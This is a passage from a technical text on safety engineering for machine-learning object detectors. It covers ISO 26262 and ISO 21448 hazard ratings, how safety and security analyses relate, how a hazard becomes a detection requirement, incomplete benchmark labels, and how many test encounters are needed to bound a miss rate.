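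ISO/PAS 8800 also depends on two hazard analyses that other people do first. If neither lists "pedestrian absent from the object list" as a possible cause of harm, the AI team has no safety requirement to meet for it.

### How a rating can end the analysis early

A hazard can also drop out because of the rating it receives. Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazardous event on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
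- *Exposure* runs from E1 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would matter.
- *Controllability* runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. Events below A are labelled QM, for quality management, which means the maker's ordinary quality processes are enough. The standard gives the levels in a table, but when all three scores are at least 1, adding them gives the same result. A total below 7 is QM, 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D.

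In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI components classified as QM can affect safety, although many engineers take QM to mean that a component has no bearing on it. The paper comes from Qualcomm, which makes chips for driver-assistance systems. Its example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar-looking road near a motorway, but the perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

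The ISO 26262 analysis rates this event QM because its scores of S2, E2 and C2 total 6. The hazard table lists the event as not safety relevant, because the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is safe, and specifies no safe state for the car. An analyst who relied only on this analysis would do no further safety work on the component.

The ISO 21448 analysis of the same event also gives S2 and C2, but it reaches a different conclusion because that standard has no QM category. If severity and controllability are both above zero, the team must assess the remaining risk and compare it with a stated criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues then derive requirements that the QM rating would have ruled out. The car must confirm its location with GPS, camera and radar, the model must output its confidence several times a second, and the car must alert the driver and slow down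 when confidence drops too far.

The example shows that the two analyses can disagree about the same event, but not how often this happens or how much risk is overlooked as a result. The scenario is hypothetical, and its remaining risk is assumed to exceed the criterion. It also concerns a wrong location rather than a missed object. ISO 21448 doesn't exempt QM components, so the problem lies in how companies apply the standards.

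The same reasoning can easily exempt a pedestrian detector from scrutiny. Suppose an engineer scores a missed pedestrian as S3 because the pedestrian may die, E2 because people rarely step out in front of the car on the roads in question, and C1 because an attentive driver will brake. The total is 6, which is QM. But a driver who has learned to trust the system may be looking at a phone, and the operator in Tempe spent a third of the trip looking down. If the driver is inattentive, controllability is closer to C3, and that change alone raises the total to 8, which is ASIL B.

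A QM rating is even less reliable as a guide to attacks. Exposure is scored low when a car rarely encounters the dangerous situation by chance, but an attacker can create that situation, for instance by choosing the road. A security team can therefore reuse the severity score from the safety analysis but shouldn't reuse the ASIL or the QM label, because both depend partly on exposure.

### Reasons to combine the analyses, and reasons to keep them apart

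The main reason to combine safety and security work is that the braking software receives the same list of detected objects, and the pedestrian suffers the same injuries, whatever caused the detector to miss the pedestrian. The car's safeguards against a missing entry have to work before anyone knows why it is missing.

An accidental failure can also become a security threat once an attacker learns of it. If testers find that a security camera misses people who crawl, a burglar who learns of this limitation can use it to get in. A list of a detector's known blind spots is therefore very useful to both a security team and an attacker. Conversely, someone who tries to fool a detector with strange clothing may discover a kind of pedestrian that it would have missed anyway.

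Separate safety and security teams can also work against each other. Suppose security engineers decide the car should shut down its detector if the model file appears to have changed. At 100 km/h, this would turn a suspected detector failure into a certain one. A joint team would be more likely to have the car slow down while relying on its other sensors.

The main argument for separating the two kinds of failure is that accidental misses have a rate, at least in principle, whereas an attacker chooses whom to harm. Testers can estimate the accidental rate by sampling encounters the way the car will meet them. As an invented example, suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 encounters, and an attacker's patch makes it miss nine times out of ten. If one encounter in a million involves the patch, the average miss probability rises by less than 1%, from 0.0001 to about 0.000101. No practical test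 would detect the change, but the person the attacker has chosen to harm faces a 90% chance of a miss.

Attack risk also changes for reasons unrelated to the car. An attack that needs a laboratory this year may need only a printer next year because someone published the code. Natural hazards such as low sun don't become more likely in this way. Security findings often have to stay confidential while safety findings need to be shared, which is another practical reason to keep separate files.

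These arguments justify estimating likelihood separately for safety hazards and security threats, but not keeping separate lists of what can go wrong. The argument from rates is also weaker for very rare accidents, because a team that has never observed a particular failure in testing doesn't know its rate either.

### How joint methods deal with likelihood

Joint methods mostly postpone deciding whether a failure is a safety hazard or a security threat. The best-known starting point is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, analysts model the controllers, sensors, actuators and people in a system, identify unsafe control actions, turn these into constraints, and look for scenarios that could violate those constraints. A variant, STPA-Sec, adds deliberate causes to the scenarios.

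For emergency braking, the steps might look like this:

1. The unsafe control action is that the car doesn't brake while a pedestrian is in its path.
2. The constraint is that the car must slow down when someone is in its path, and also when it can't establish whether anyone is there.
3. The scenarios include a dazzled camera, a model that scores the pedestrian as background, a patch and a backdoor.
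4. The team estimates a rate for the dazzled camera and the weak model, and rates the patch and the backdoor by how feasible they are.

The first three steps don't require probabilities, so the safety and security engineers can do them together. They do the last step separately, and they should not add their estimates together, because a feasibility rating of "easy" is not a number of attacks per hour. The constraint in step 2 applies to all scenarios, including ones the team hasn't thought of.

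SAHARA, a method developed for cars, keeps the security and hazard analyses separate. Analysts rate each threat by the resources and knowledge an attacker would need and by how critical the outcome would be, then pass any threat that could injure someone to the ordinary hazard analysis. This is easier to add to an existing ISO 26262 process, but a patch on a bag could still be missed at the handover if neither side regards it as a threat to the car.

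The standards require less than either method. ISO/SAE 21434 requires a company to set up communication channels between security and related disciplines, for example to exchange threat scenarios and hazard information, or to discuss security requirements that conflict with safety ones. ISO describes ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 as complementary and often implemented together. UN R155 requires approval authorities to have staff with both security skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, such as ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and an earlier edition of ISO 21448. A company could meet all of this with regular meetings and two separate documents. Whether a fully joint analysis catches more failures than two well-coordinated ones is still largely a matter of opinion.

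### Three systems side by side

A joint analysis can begin with five questions. The answers below are examples, and a team would have to check them for its own site or vehicle.

| | Pedestrian braking | School weapon detection | Ranger alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm can follow a miss? | The car kills or injures a pedestrian | A gunman shoots students or staff before anyone reacts | Poachers kill an animal, or surprise a ranger |
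| Who relies on the output? | The braking software, with the driver as a backup who may not be watching | School staff and police, who also rely on people seeing or hearing the attack | The ranger on duty, often far from the camera |
| How long is there to respond? | One to three seconds | Seconds once the gun is out; minutes if a camera sees it outside the building | Minutes to hours, depending on the nearest patrol |
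| Who would gain by causing a miss? | Few people: someone targeting a victim, a blackmailer or a vandal | The gunman | Poachers, and anyone they pay for information |
| What else stands in the way? | The driver, radar or lidar if fitted, and the pedestrian's own caution | Locked doors, school officers and witnesses | Patrols, fences and informants |

The fourth row makes the biggest difference. Nearly everyone a car meets would like to be detected. A pedestrian may wear dark clothes, but not to fool the car. For the school and the reserve, almost every encounter that matters involves a person who would rather not be seen. Much of what these people do is ordinary concealment, such as keeping a pistol under a jacket or walking behind trees. This doesn't involve attacking the model, but it still means their behaviour depends on the detector.

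The argument for separating accidental miss rates from attacks is weaker when the people a system must detect are trying to avoid it. Testers at a wildlife reserve might measure how often a thermal camera detects colleagues who walk past it upright, but it will probably detect poachers who know where it is less often. To test such a system, they need people who are trying to get past it, and the result will depend on how hard those people try. For a car's detector, by contrast, a miss rate measured in ordinary traffic applies to almost all real encounters, so the team can treat attacks as a separate and much smaller group.

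The time available to respond affects which safeguards are practical. There is no time for a person to check a car's detections, so any second opinion must be automatic. Rangers often do have time, and could review doubtful images that the detector would otherwise discard. In a school, the time available depends on where the cameras are. A camera at the car park might give staff time to lock doors, but one in the cafeteria gives them almost none, as at Antioch.

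Teams tend to be too optimistic in the last row because they list safeguards that fail together. Darkness makes a pedestrian harder for both the camera and the driver to see. A poacher who has paid an insider for the camera positions may also have bought the patrol schedule.

### Whether harm to wildlife is a safety loss

If a ranger's detector misses a poacher and a rhino dies, the death would not count as harm under the automotive standards. ISO 26262, as quoted in the online glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, defines harm as physical injury or damage to the health of persons. ISO/SAE similarly defines a damage scenario by its effect on a road user, and a road user as a person. Neither definition would cover an eagle struck by a turbine blade.

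Other definitions are wider. IEC 61508 includes damage to property and the environment. In STPA, stakeholders decide at the start which losses to prevent, so a reserve can include the death of a protected animal.

One can reasonably object to ranking wildlife losses as safety losses. Safety engineering has strict rules partly because human lives are at stake, and a single severity scale would force a team to decide how many rhino deaths are as serious as one ranger's death. The ranking could also endanger staff, for example if a lone ranger is sent towards armed men because the alert has top priority.

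It makes sense for a conservation project to count wildlife deaths as losses and score them on a separate scale from human harm. The detector exists to protect the animals, and an analysis that left them out would show almost no losses from a detector that misses every poacher who avoids the staff. The same failures often endanger people also. A missed poacher may shoot at a patrol, and an undetected elephant on a railway line can endanger a train's passengers.

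### Outside the car industry

No dedicated standard appears to exist for assuring the safety of AI detectors in surveillance or conservation. Video surveillance has the IEC 62676 standards, which cover security camera systems and include guidance on how large a person should appear in the picture and on testing video analytics. These help with choosing and positioning cameras, but they are standards for security equipment and don't provide the equivalent of an ISO 26262 hazard analysis or an ISO 21448 assessment of remaining risk. Wildlife detectors don't seem to have a comparable set of equipment standards.

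Two general documents can fill part of the gap. Across all industries, IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems and ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on AI in safety functions. ISO also allows ISO/PAS 8800 to be used as a reference for AI components outside the vehicle that lack their own guidance. This refers to equipment that affects road safety, such as a roadside camera that detects objects for passing cars. A school or a reserve could still follow the approach to training data and testing in ISO/PAS 8800, but would have to do its own hazard analysis because the document contains none.

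The buyer of a gun detector has to ask for the hazard and threat analysis that a car maker must do anyway, because no approval authority will refuse the detector if its vendor never considered how someone might evade it. If the contract doesn't require this analysis, the vendor may not do it, and the buyer may learn the detector's limits only after an incident. Before installation, the school district at Antioch could have asked for a plan showing which parts of each room the cameras covered and at what distance the software could still detect a pistol. The plan wouldn't have stopped the shooting, but it would have shown staff where they could not rely on an alert.

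## Turning a hazard into a detection requirement

A hazard analysis for emergency braking produces statements such as "the car must slow down when someone is in its path". Nobody can test a detector against that statement, because it contains no number and applies to the whole car. A detection requirement has to state which misses count, over what period, and how rare they must be.

### From an hourly target to a miss probability

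Suppose a car maker decides that harmful silent misses of pedestrians may happen at most once in 10 million hours of driving. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) The car has 10 pedestrian encounters an hour, and its monitor has a coverage of 90%. Rearranging the formula for silent failures per hour gives the miss probability that the detector is allowed in each encounter:

allowed miss probability = target per hour ÷ (encounters per hour × (1 − coverage) × share of silent misses that cause harm)

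If every silent miss causes harm, the allowed miss rate is 0.0000001 ÷ (10 × 0.1 × 1), or 1 in 10 million encounters. If only 1 silent miss in 100 causes harm, because the pedestrian usually steps back or the driver brakes, the allowed rate rises to 1 in 100,000.

That one assumption makes the requirement a hundred times easier to meet, so it needs evidence as much as the detector does. The same goes for the other factors:

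| Factor | Evidence that could support it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Target per hour | Accident statistics for human drivers, or a regulator's limit | The figure may cover all accidents, and missed pedestrians should use up only part of it |
| Encounters per hour | People counting pedestrians in recordings from the planned routes | A count taken from the detector's own output leaves out everyone it missed |
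| Coverage | Trials in which engineers provoke misses and time the alarm | Provoked misses may be easier to notice than real ones |
| Share that cause harm | Simulations that delete a pedestrian from the object list, and records of near misses | Simulated drivers and pedestrians may react better than real ones |

The harm share must cover only the misses that the monitor did not flag. Many of these probably happen in the dark, when the driver is also less likely to see the pedestrian, so an average over all misses would be too low.

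Engineers can also count the same safeguard twice. If assuming an attentive driver helped lower the ASIL that sets the hourly target, they shouldn't assume one again when they estimate the harm share.

### Why recall per frame is the wrong unit

Test reports usually give recall over individual images. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car can no longer stop in time after ten misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in ten given consecutive frames would be 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. But if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, it is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9%, which is nearly 400 million times higher.

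Recall per frame is 90% in both cases. In the second case, the detector loses a pedestrian after about 1 in 90 of the frames in which it detects them, and then misses them for ten frames on average. Over a ten-second encounter at 30 frames per second, it is more likely than not to miss the pedestrian for at least ten frames in a row.

A requirement should therefore limit the share of encounters in which the detector misses someone for long enough to matter. That duration depends on the car's speed, brakes and tracker. Per-frame recall is useful for comparing versions of a detector during development, but it doesn't determine the probability of such a miss in an encounter.

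### ISCaP: linking crashes to frames

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that safety arguments for automated cars often leave out the step of turning a hazard into a detection requirement. They cite two sample claims from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

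Their Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for the missing part of the argument. It works as follows:

1. *Set the limit.* The team limits the probability that the car is in a crash caused by a perception error at any given moment. The argument assumes that the rest of the car works as designed.
2. *Divide it among hazards.* Each hazard pairs a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left might miss an oncoming vehicle for several frames. Part of the limit is reserved for situations that nobody listed. A US list of pre-crash scenarios covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, so the remaining 0.6% could be a starting point for this reserve.
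3. *Break each hazard into factors.* The team multiplies the frequency of the situation, the probability of the error sequence in that situation, and the probability that a crash follows. It also has to show that no other error sequence could cause a crash there.
4. *Separate the difficult conditions.* Rain, poor light or an unusual paint colour can make errors more likely without changing how the car drives. Weather records and vehicle sales figures can show how common these conditions are.
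5. *Convert sequences to frames.* A formula links the probability of the whole sequence to the error rate in single frames. It can differ between conditions. Errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, but those caused by a reflective car body will recur in every frame.
6. *Test the detector.* Testers use images from the relevant situation and condition, count only the errors that belong to the hazard, and add a margin for sampling error.

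The team can derive a requirement for the detector from a safety target, or derive a limit on the crash rate from test results. Retraining the detector means redoing the tests and recalculating the limits, but the structure of the argument stays the same.

Salay and colleagues apply the template to a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. As in the earlier stopped-car case, a crash takes at least 14 misses: nine before the tracker drops the stopped car, and five more because 0.48 seconds without braking at the worst moment is enough to cause a crash. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and they pessimistically assume that misses in any 14 of those frames cause a crash, even if they are not consecutive.

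| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Highest plausible share of approaches | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the results gives a crash probability of about 0.0001 per approach. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets this situation at every intersection, or once every 500 metres. At 40 km/h, that is 80 approaches an hour, which gives an upper limit of about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 125 hours. This is a pessimistic limit rather than a prediction, but it is far too high to support a safety claim.

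Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, even though the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them. With only 67 test frames, the margin for sampling error is large. More images of crowded scenes would probably lower the limit more than a modest improvement to the detector would.

The calculation can underestimate the risk because its formula treats missed frames as independent events. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss every later frame too. If 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles were a type of trailer that the detector never recognises, that alone would add 0.001 to the crash probability per approach, ten times the calculated limit. A team can't treat the result as an upper limit until it has looked for such vehicles.

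### An aircraft example that starts from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses one to derive a recall requirement for an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera on the aircraft looks for no-entry signs at the airport, and the system warns the crew when they approach one. (The analysis leaves out automatic braking.)

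An alert can be missing while all the equipment is working, so Pai's corrected fault tree includes silent failure as a separate event. An earlier analysis of the same system had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function.

The pilots look for the signs themselves, so the analysis rates a malfunction of the alert as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree divides this allowance among the possible causes. Adjusted for the length of a flight and the number of signs, the detector's share allows it to fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

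The next step is to convert this into a limit per image. The detector has to find the sign from up to 85 metres away. At 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react and braking at 6 m/s², the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. That leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for detection. The system bases its decision on 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six.

If the images are independent, the allowance permits a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which means a recall of at least 90% in testing. The 12.4% limit depends heavily on the confirmation rule. It would rise to about 17.7% if five detections were enough and fall to about 8.7% if seven were required. Requiring fewer detections would also make false alerts more likely.

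Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, and concludes that the calculation can set the requirement but can't verify that a detector meets it. For example, a detector that finds the same nine signs out of ten in every image has a recall of 90%, but it would always miss the tenth sign. It would fail at 1 sign in 10, hundreds of times more often than the target allows. Pai keeps the limit per taxi operation as a separate requirement, which this detector would fail even if it passed the recall test.

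The method counts a wrong label on a no-entry sign as a miss. It doesn't yet cover false detections or other classification errors, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

### No agreed target for driverless trains

Both methods start from a target that someone else has set. For driverless trains, engineers haven't agreed on one. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, describe several proposals:

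- One risk analysis assigns automated driving functions safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. Each level permits a tenth of the dangerous failures of the level below, so this range spans a factor of 100.
- safe.trAIn, a research project on a driverless regional train, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate.
- A simple comparison with human drivers assumes one error in 1,000 hours.

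The last two figures are hard to compare because one is per demand and the other is per hour. If a train met a dangerous obstacle every 10 hours, a 1% failure probability would also mean one failure in 1,000 hours. If it met one every 1,000 hours, the same 1% would mean one failure in 100,000 hours.

The human benchmark is also in doubt. Thomas and Conrad cite an accident study which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. By that standard, a system could fail 70% of the time and still match a driver. Some of those collisions probably happen because trains take so long to stop, and a better detector can only partly make up for that. Thomas and Conrad think better data on drivers and obstacles could justify much less demanding targets, provided the authorities and the public accept them.

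### Measures that give dangerous objects more weight

A requirement also has to state which objects matter, since recall, like average precision, counts them all equally. Ceccarelli and Montecchi instead give each object a weight between 0 and 1, based on three quantities:

- its current distance from the vehicle
- how close it will come if neither changes speed or direction
- how long it will take to reach that closest point

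Each quantity has a limit beyond which it no longer counts. Within the limit, its score is 1 − (value ÷ limit)². The three scores combine as follows:

weight = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − closeness score) × (1 − time score)

A single high score gives an object a high weight. Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all objects present.

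In an invented example, the limits are 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds. Car A is 15 metres away and will pass within 2 metres of the vehicle in 2 seconds, so its weight is almost exactly 1. Car B is 27 metres away and driving off, so its weight is 0.19. A detector that finds only one of them has an ordinary recall of 50%. Its safety-weighted recall is 84% if it finds A and 16% if it finds B.

The measure can understate a miss because, for detected objects, its numerator uses the detector's own estimates of position and speed. A detector that overestimates the danger from one car can therefore partly offset a miss elsewhere.

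The settings affect how often these weights change the ranking of Ceccarelli and Montecchi's nine detectors. Under the strictest rule for matching boxes to cars, ranking by weighted instead of ordinary average precision changed the order in 567 of 1,500 combinations of limits. Under the loosest rule, it changed the order in 1,425. But the differences in score can be tiny. In one setting, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi picked from those with the largest changes in ranking, the top detector on ordinary average precision scored 0.722 to its closest rival's 0.717, but on the weighted version it scored 0.7895 to the rival's 0.7903.

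*Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) reports a much larger reversal using planning KL-divergence (PKL). A planner predicts where the vehicle will be over the next four seconds, once from the true objects and once from the detector's output. PKL measures how far the two predictions differ, and a perfect detector scores 0. REG, a lidar detector, had an average precision of 0.45, against 0.32 for the camera-based FCOS3D. Yet REG's median PKL was 22.7 and FCOS3D's was 0.99, so the detector with the higher average precision distorted the planned path far more. One reason is that PKL also depends on an object's estimated size, direction and speed.

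This makes REG the riskier choice for that planner, but doesn't prove that REG would cause more crashes. The comparison used ten 20-second recordings. Ceccarelli and Montecchi also warn that PKL doesn't measure safety, since even a small change in path can be dangerous.

In one of their examples, REG dropped a bus because its confidence was below 0.55, the threshold they had chosen because it gave the best PKL. Keeping every box with a high danger weight, whatever its confidence, restored the bus and moved the planned path closer to the ideal one. Across all ten recordings, however, even a stricter version of this rule raised the median PKL to 27.3, because it also kept many boxes around objects that didn't exist.

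Any average can hide a missed bus in this way, so a team also needs a firm minimum requirement for detecting nearby objects. Ceccarelli and Montecchi list alternatives, including one by Lyssenko and colleagues, who measure the distance up to which a detector misses no pedestrian. A team can compare this distance directly with the car's stopping distance.

### Which wrong labels count as misses

A wrong label matters if it makes the vehicle or operator respond differently in a way that could cause harm. For a car, the main cases might look like this:

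| True object | Label given | Does it count as a miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pole | Yes. The planner expects the object to stay where it is |
| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Often. The planner may predict the wrong speed or path |
| Car | Van | No, if the planner treats both in the same way |
| Ambulance with its siren on | Van | Yes, if the car has to give way to it |
| Pole | Pedestrian | No, but it can cause needless braking |

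Average precision penalises confusion between two classes in the same way whether or not the planner treats them alike. A car labelled as a van counts as one missed car and one false van, just as a pedestrian labelled as a pole counts as one missed pedestrian and one false pole. Testers can avoid this by merging classes that the planner treats alike before calculating recall.

Even a harmless confusion can become dangerous if the label keeps changing and each change erases the object's tracking history, as happened in Tempe. A car that alternated between "car" and "van" could then lose its predicted path, although either label alone would have been fine. The requirement therefore also has to limit label changes, unless the tracker keeps an object's history when its label changes.

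### Requirements for an intruder alert and a wildlife alert

A security operator needs the detector to find an intruder in only a few frames to raise an alert. Someone who takes 30 seconds to cross a yard appears in 150 frames at 5 frames per second, so recall per frame could be quite low, as long as the detector doesn't miss the same person throughout. Because intruders are rare, the requirement should limit the probability of a miss per intrusion rather than per hour.

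The requirement also needs a strict limit on false alarms. Fifty cameras at 5 frames per second produce 21.6 million frames a day. If one frame in a million triggered a false alarm, the operator would get about 22 a day and might start to ignore them. A requirement that limits only misses would encourage the vendor to lower the confidence threshold until false alarms reached that level.

The unit of detection for a wildlife camera depends on the camera's purpose. If a camera warns train drivers about elephants on the line, one detection is enough for a whole herd, so the herd counts as one encounter. A population survey using the same camera would need to count every animal.

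The requirements might then read as follows, with invented numbers:

| | Intruder alert | Elephant alert on a railway |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Alert the operator to at least 95 of 100 people who cross the fence, including people trying to avoid the cameras | Alert the train driver to at least 99 of 100 herds that approach the track |
| Deadline | 10 seconds after the person comes into view | Before the train is too close to stop |
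| Wrong labels that count as misses | Person labelled as a dog or deer | Elephant labelled as a cow, if cows raise no alert |
| Wrong labels that don't | One type of vehicle labelled as another | Cow labelled as an elephant, within the limit on false alarms |
| Limit on false alarms | 5 per shift | 1 per week, because each one stops a train |

For both systems, the deadline has to cover the whole chain, from the camera through the network to the person who responds.

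## Testing how often the detector misses

A requirement such as "miss at most 1 in 100,000 pedestrian encounters" gives testers a number to check. Running the detector on a public benchmark isn't enough to show whether it meets that requirement, because the result depends on which encounters the benchmark includes, how accurately they are labelled, and how many there are.

### Choosing which encounters to record

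The team starts by listing the conditions in which the detector has to work, which car engineers call the operational design domain. For emergency braking, the list might cover city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not snow. The test then gives no evidence about how the detector performs in snow, so the car needs another way to recognise snow and switch the function off.

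The recordings should contain encounters in roughly the proportions that the car will meet. Picking routes and times at random achieves this better than picking interesting clips. Using a detector to pick clips is risky because it can leave out the objects that detectors miss. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, built a dataset of French railway signals from 41 videos. They selected frames by running a pretrained detector at a low threshold, then labelled every visible signal in those frames by hand. The low threshold reduces this risk, but a signal that the detector missed completely could enter the 3,414 images only if the detector found something else in the same frame. Miss rates measured on these images are therefore probably too low. A railway could avoid the problem by using a map of its signals to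 select frames.

All frames from a journey should go into either the training data or the test data. If a team splits individual frames at random, near-identical images of the same pedestrian end up in both sets, and the test understates how often the detector will miss pedestrians on a new street.

### People whom nobody labelled

Testers calculate recall against boxes that human annotators drew. If the annotators and the detector both overlook a pedestrian, the test counts no miss.

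This happens often in the standard datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-labelled four of them. Annotators marked every possible object with a point, adding to each other's marks over three rounds. Others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. Experts then searched a random sample of 600 images per dataset (all 500 validation images for Cityscapes) for visible objects that the original and new labels left out:

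| Dataset | Missing from the original labels | Missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 41.5% | 11.6% |

The KITTI figure overstates the dataset creators' mistakes because it includes objects in regions they deliberately marked "don't care". Many of the unlabelled objects are also small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels tall, the number of missing labels on KITTI was 2.4% of the number of original labels. That is still one unlabelled object for every 42 labelled ones, far too many for a test that has to detect one miss in 100,000.

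How much missing labels distort measured recall depends on how often the detector misses the unlabelled objects. Suppose, hypothetically, that the labels leave out 11.1% of objects, and the detector misses 5% of the labelled objects and 50% of the unlabelled ones. Its true miss rate is 0.889 × 5% + 0.111 × 50%, or about 10%, twice the rate measured in the test. Missing labels also inflate the false alarm count, because a correct box around an unlabelled pedestrian counts as a false alarm. If a team raises the confidence threshold to remove such boxes, the detector will miss real pedestrians it had previously detected.

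Penquitt and colleagues found that switching to the new labels lowered YOLOv8-L's average recall on COCO from 62.4% to 58%. (This measure averages over several IoU requirements and allows ten boxes per image.) On KITTI, it fell from 78.3% to 35.4%, probably in part because the model had learned from the original labels to ignore objects the annotators had left unlabeled. On Cityscapes, it rose from 43.7% to 51.5%. The ranking of detectors stayed largely the same, so the original labels are still useful for choosing between models, but not for estimating how often a model misses objects.

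A safety argument can overlook the need for accurate labels. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) wrote a safety argument for a pedestrian detector in formal logic. They assumed that the training images faithfully represented the operating conditions and that the detector's boxes, once enlarged by a fixed ratio, covered every labelled pedestrian in those images. Using a theorem prover, they found that these assumptions did not imply that the boxes would cover every real pedestrian. They also had to assume that each label surrounds its pedestrian and add a simple geometric rule.

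### Finding the missing people

Testers can estimate how often a detector misses, even without complete labels, by comparing it with a second sensor. If lidar finds 1,000 pedestrians and the camera's detector finds 970 of them, the detector missed 3% of those people. The estimate is too low if both sensors tend to miss the same people, such as those who are far away or half hidden by a parked car.

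Testers can also use later frames of a recording to find earlier misses. When the detector finds a pedestrian at 15 metres, they can play the recording backwards and check whether the same person was already visible at 40 metres. This reveals late detections, but not people the detector never found.

To find people the detector missed, someone has to look at images in which it reported nobody. If 1 in 10,000 such images contains a missed person, an auditor needs to view about 30,000 of them, chosen independently at random, for a 95% chance of finding even one. Auditors can save time by starting with images in which the driver braked or a box scored just below the detection threshold. They still need a random sample to estimate how often such misses occur, because hand-picked images would bias the estimate.

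A second detector can suggest where to look for label errors. Penquitt and colleagues compared several automatic methods for finding them, and the simplest did best. It takes the detector's boxes that match no label and ranks them by confidence. At its best balance between finding errors and avoiding false alarms on Cityscapes, it found 44% of the known errors, and 28% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. Reviewing every unmatched box would have found 99.6% of the known errors, but would have required checking about 67 boxes for each one. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) similarly reports that false detections by the reference model affect the search.

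Corrected labels need an audit too. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), experts checked 200 random images from a corrected version of KITTI and found only two pedestrians who were arguably missing from the labels. But with so few images, the true share of images with an unlabeled pedestrian could still be about 3%.

### Fog, darkness and different groups of people

A single miss rate can hide a condition in which the detector performs badly, so testers should report results separately for each one. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how much the choice of threshold matters. They took the YOLOv8x detector and set its threshold so that it should miss at most 20% of objects on average. They tested it on DAWN, a set of real traffic images in bad weather, and on BDD100K, a larger driving dataset:

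| Test images | How they set the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (DAWN) | Once, for all weather | 25.1% | not given |
| Fog, rain, sand and snow (DAWN) | Separately for each | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| Night (BDD100K) | On clear days | 28% to 36% | not given |
| Night (BDD100K) | Separately for each night condition | within the 20% limit | 43 to 117 |

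A threshold that worked in daylight allowed up to 1.8 times as many misses as permitted at night. Lowering it brought misses down to the permitted level but produced more false alarms than any car could brake for. Between 11% and 18% of objects never got a matching box, even when the detector kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, so no threshold would catch them.

These are early results from a preprint, and DAWN supplied only 889 usable images. They count distant vehicles as well as nearby pedestrians, so they don't estimate how often a car would fail to brake. They agree with an earlier result that Taylor and colleagues cite, in which Oksuz, Joy and Dokania trained a detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another. The unfamiliar images in that test mainly caused misses. At its chosen threshold, the detector missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were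 wrong.

Testers should also split results by the kind of person. In tests, pedestrian detectors have tended to miss children more often than adults, probably partly because a child fills fewer pixels at the same distance. Findings on skin tone and gender are less consistent and vary with the dataset and the lighting. Wheelchair users and people lying in the road may be too rare in ordinary recordings for any comparison, so the team has to record them on purpose.

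### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the detector has a true miss probability of *p* per encounter, and testers run it on *n* independent encounters. The chance that they see no misses at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If testers see no misses in *n* independent encounters, they can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

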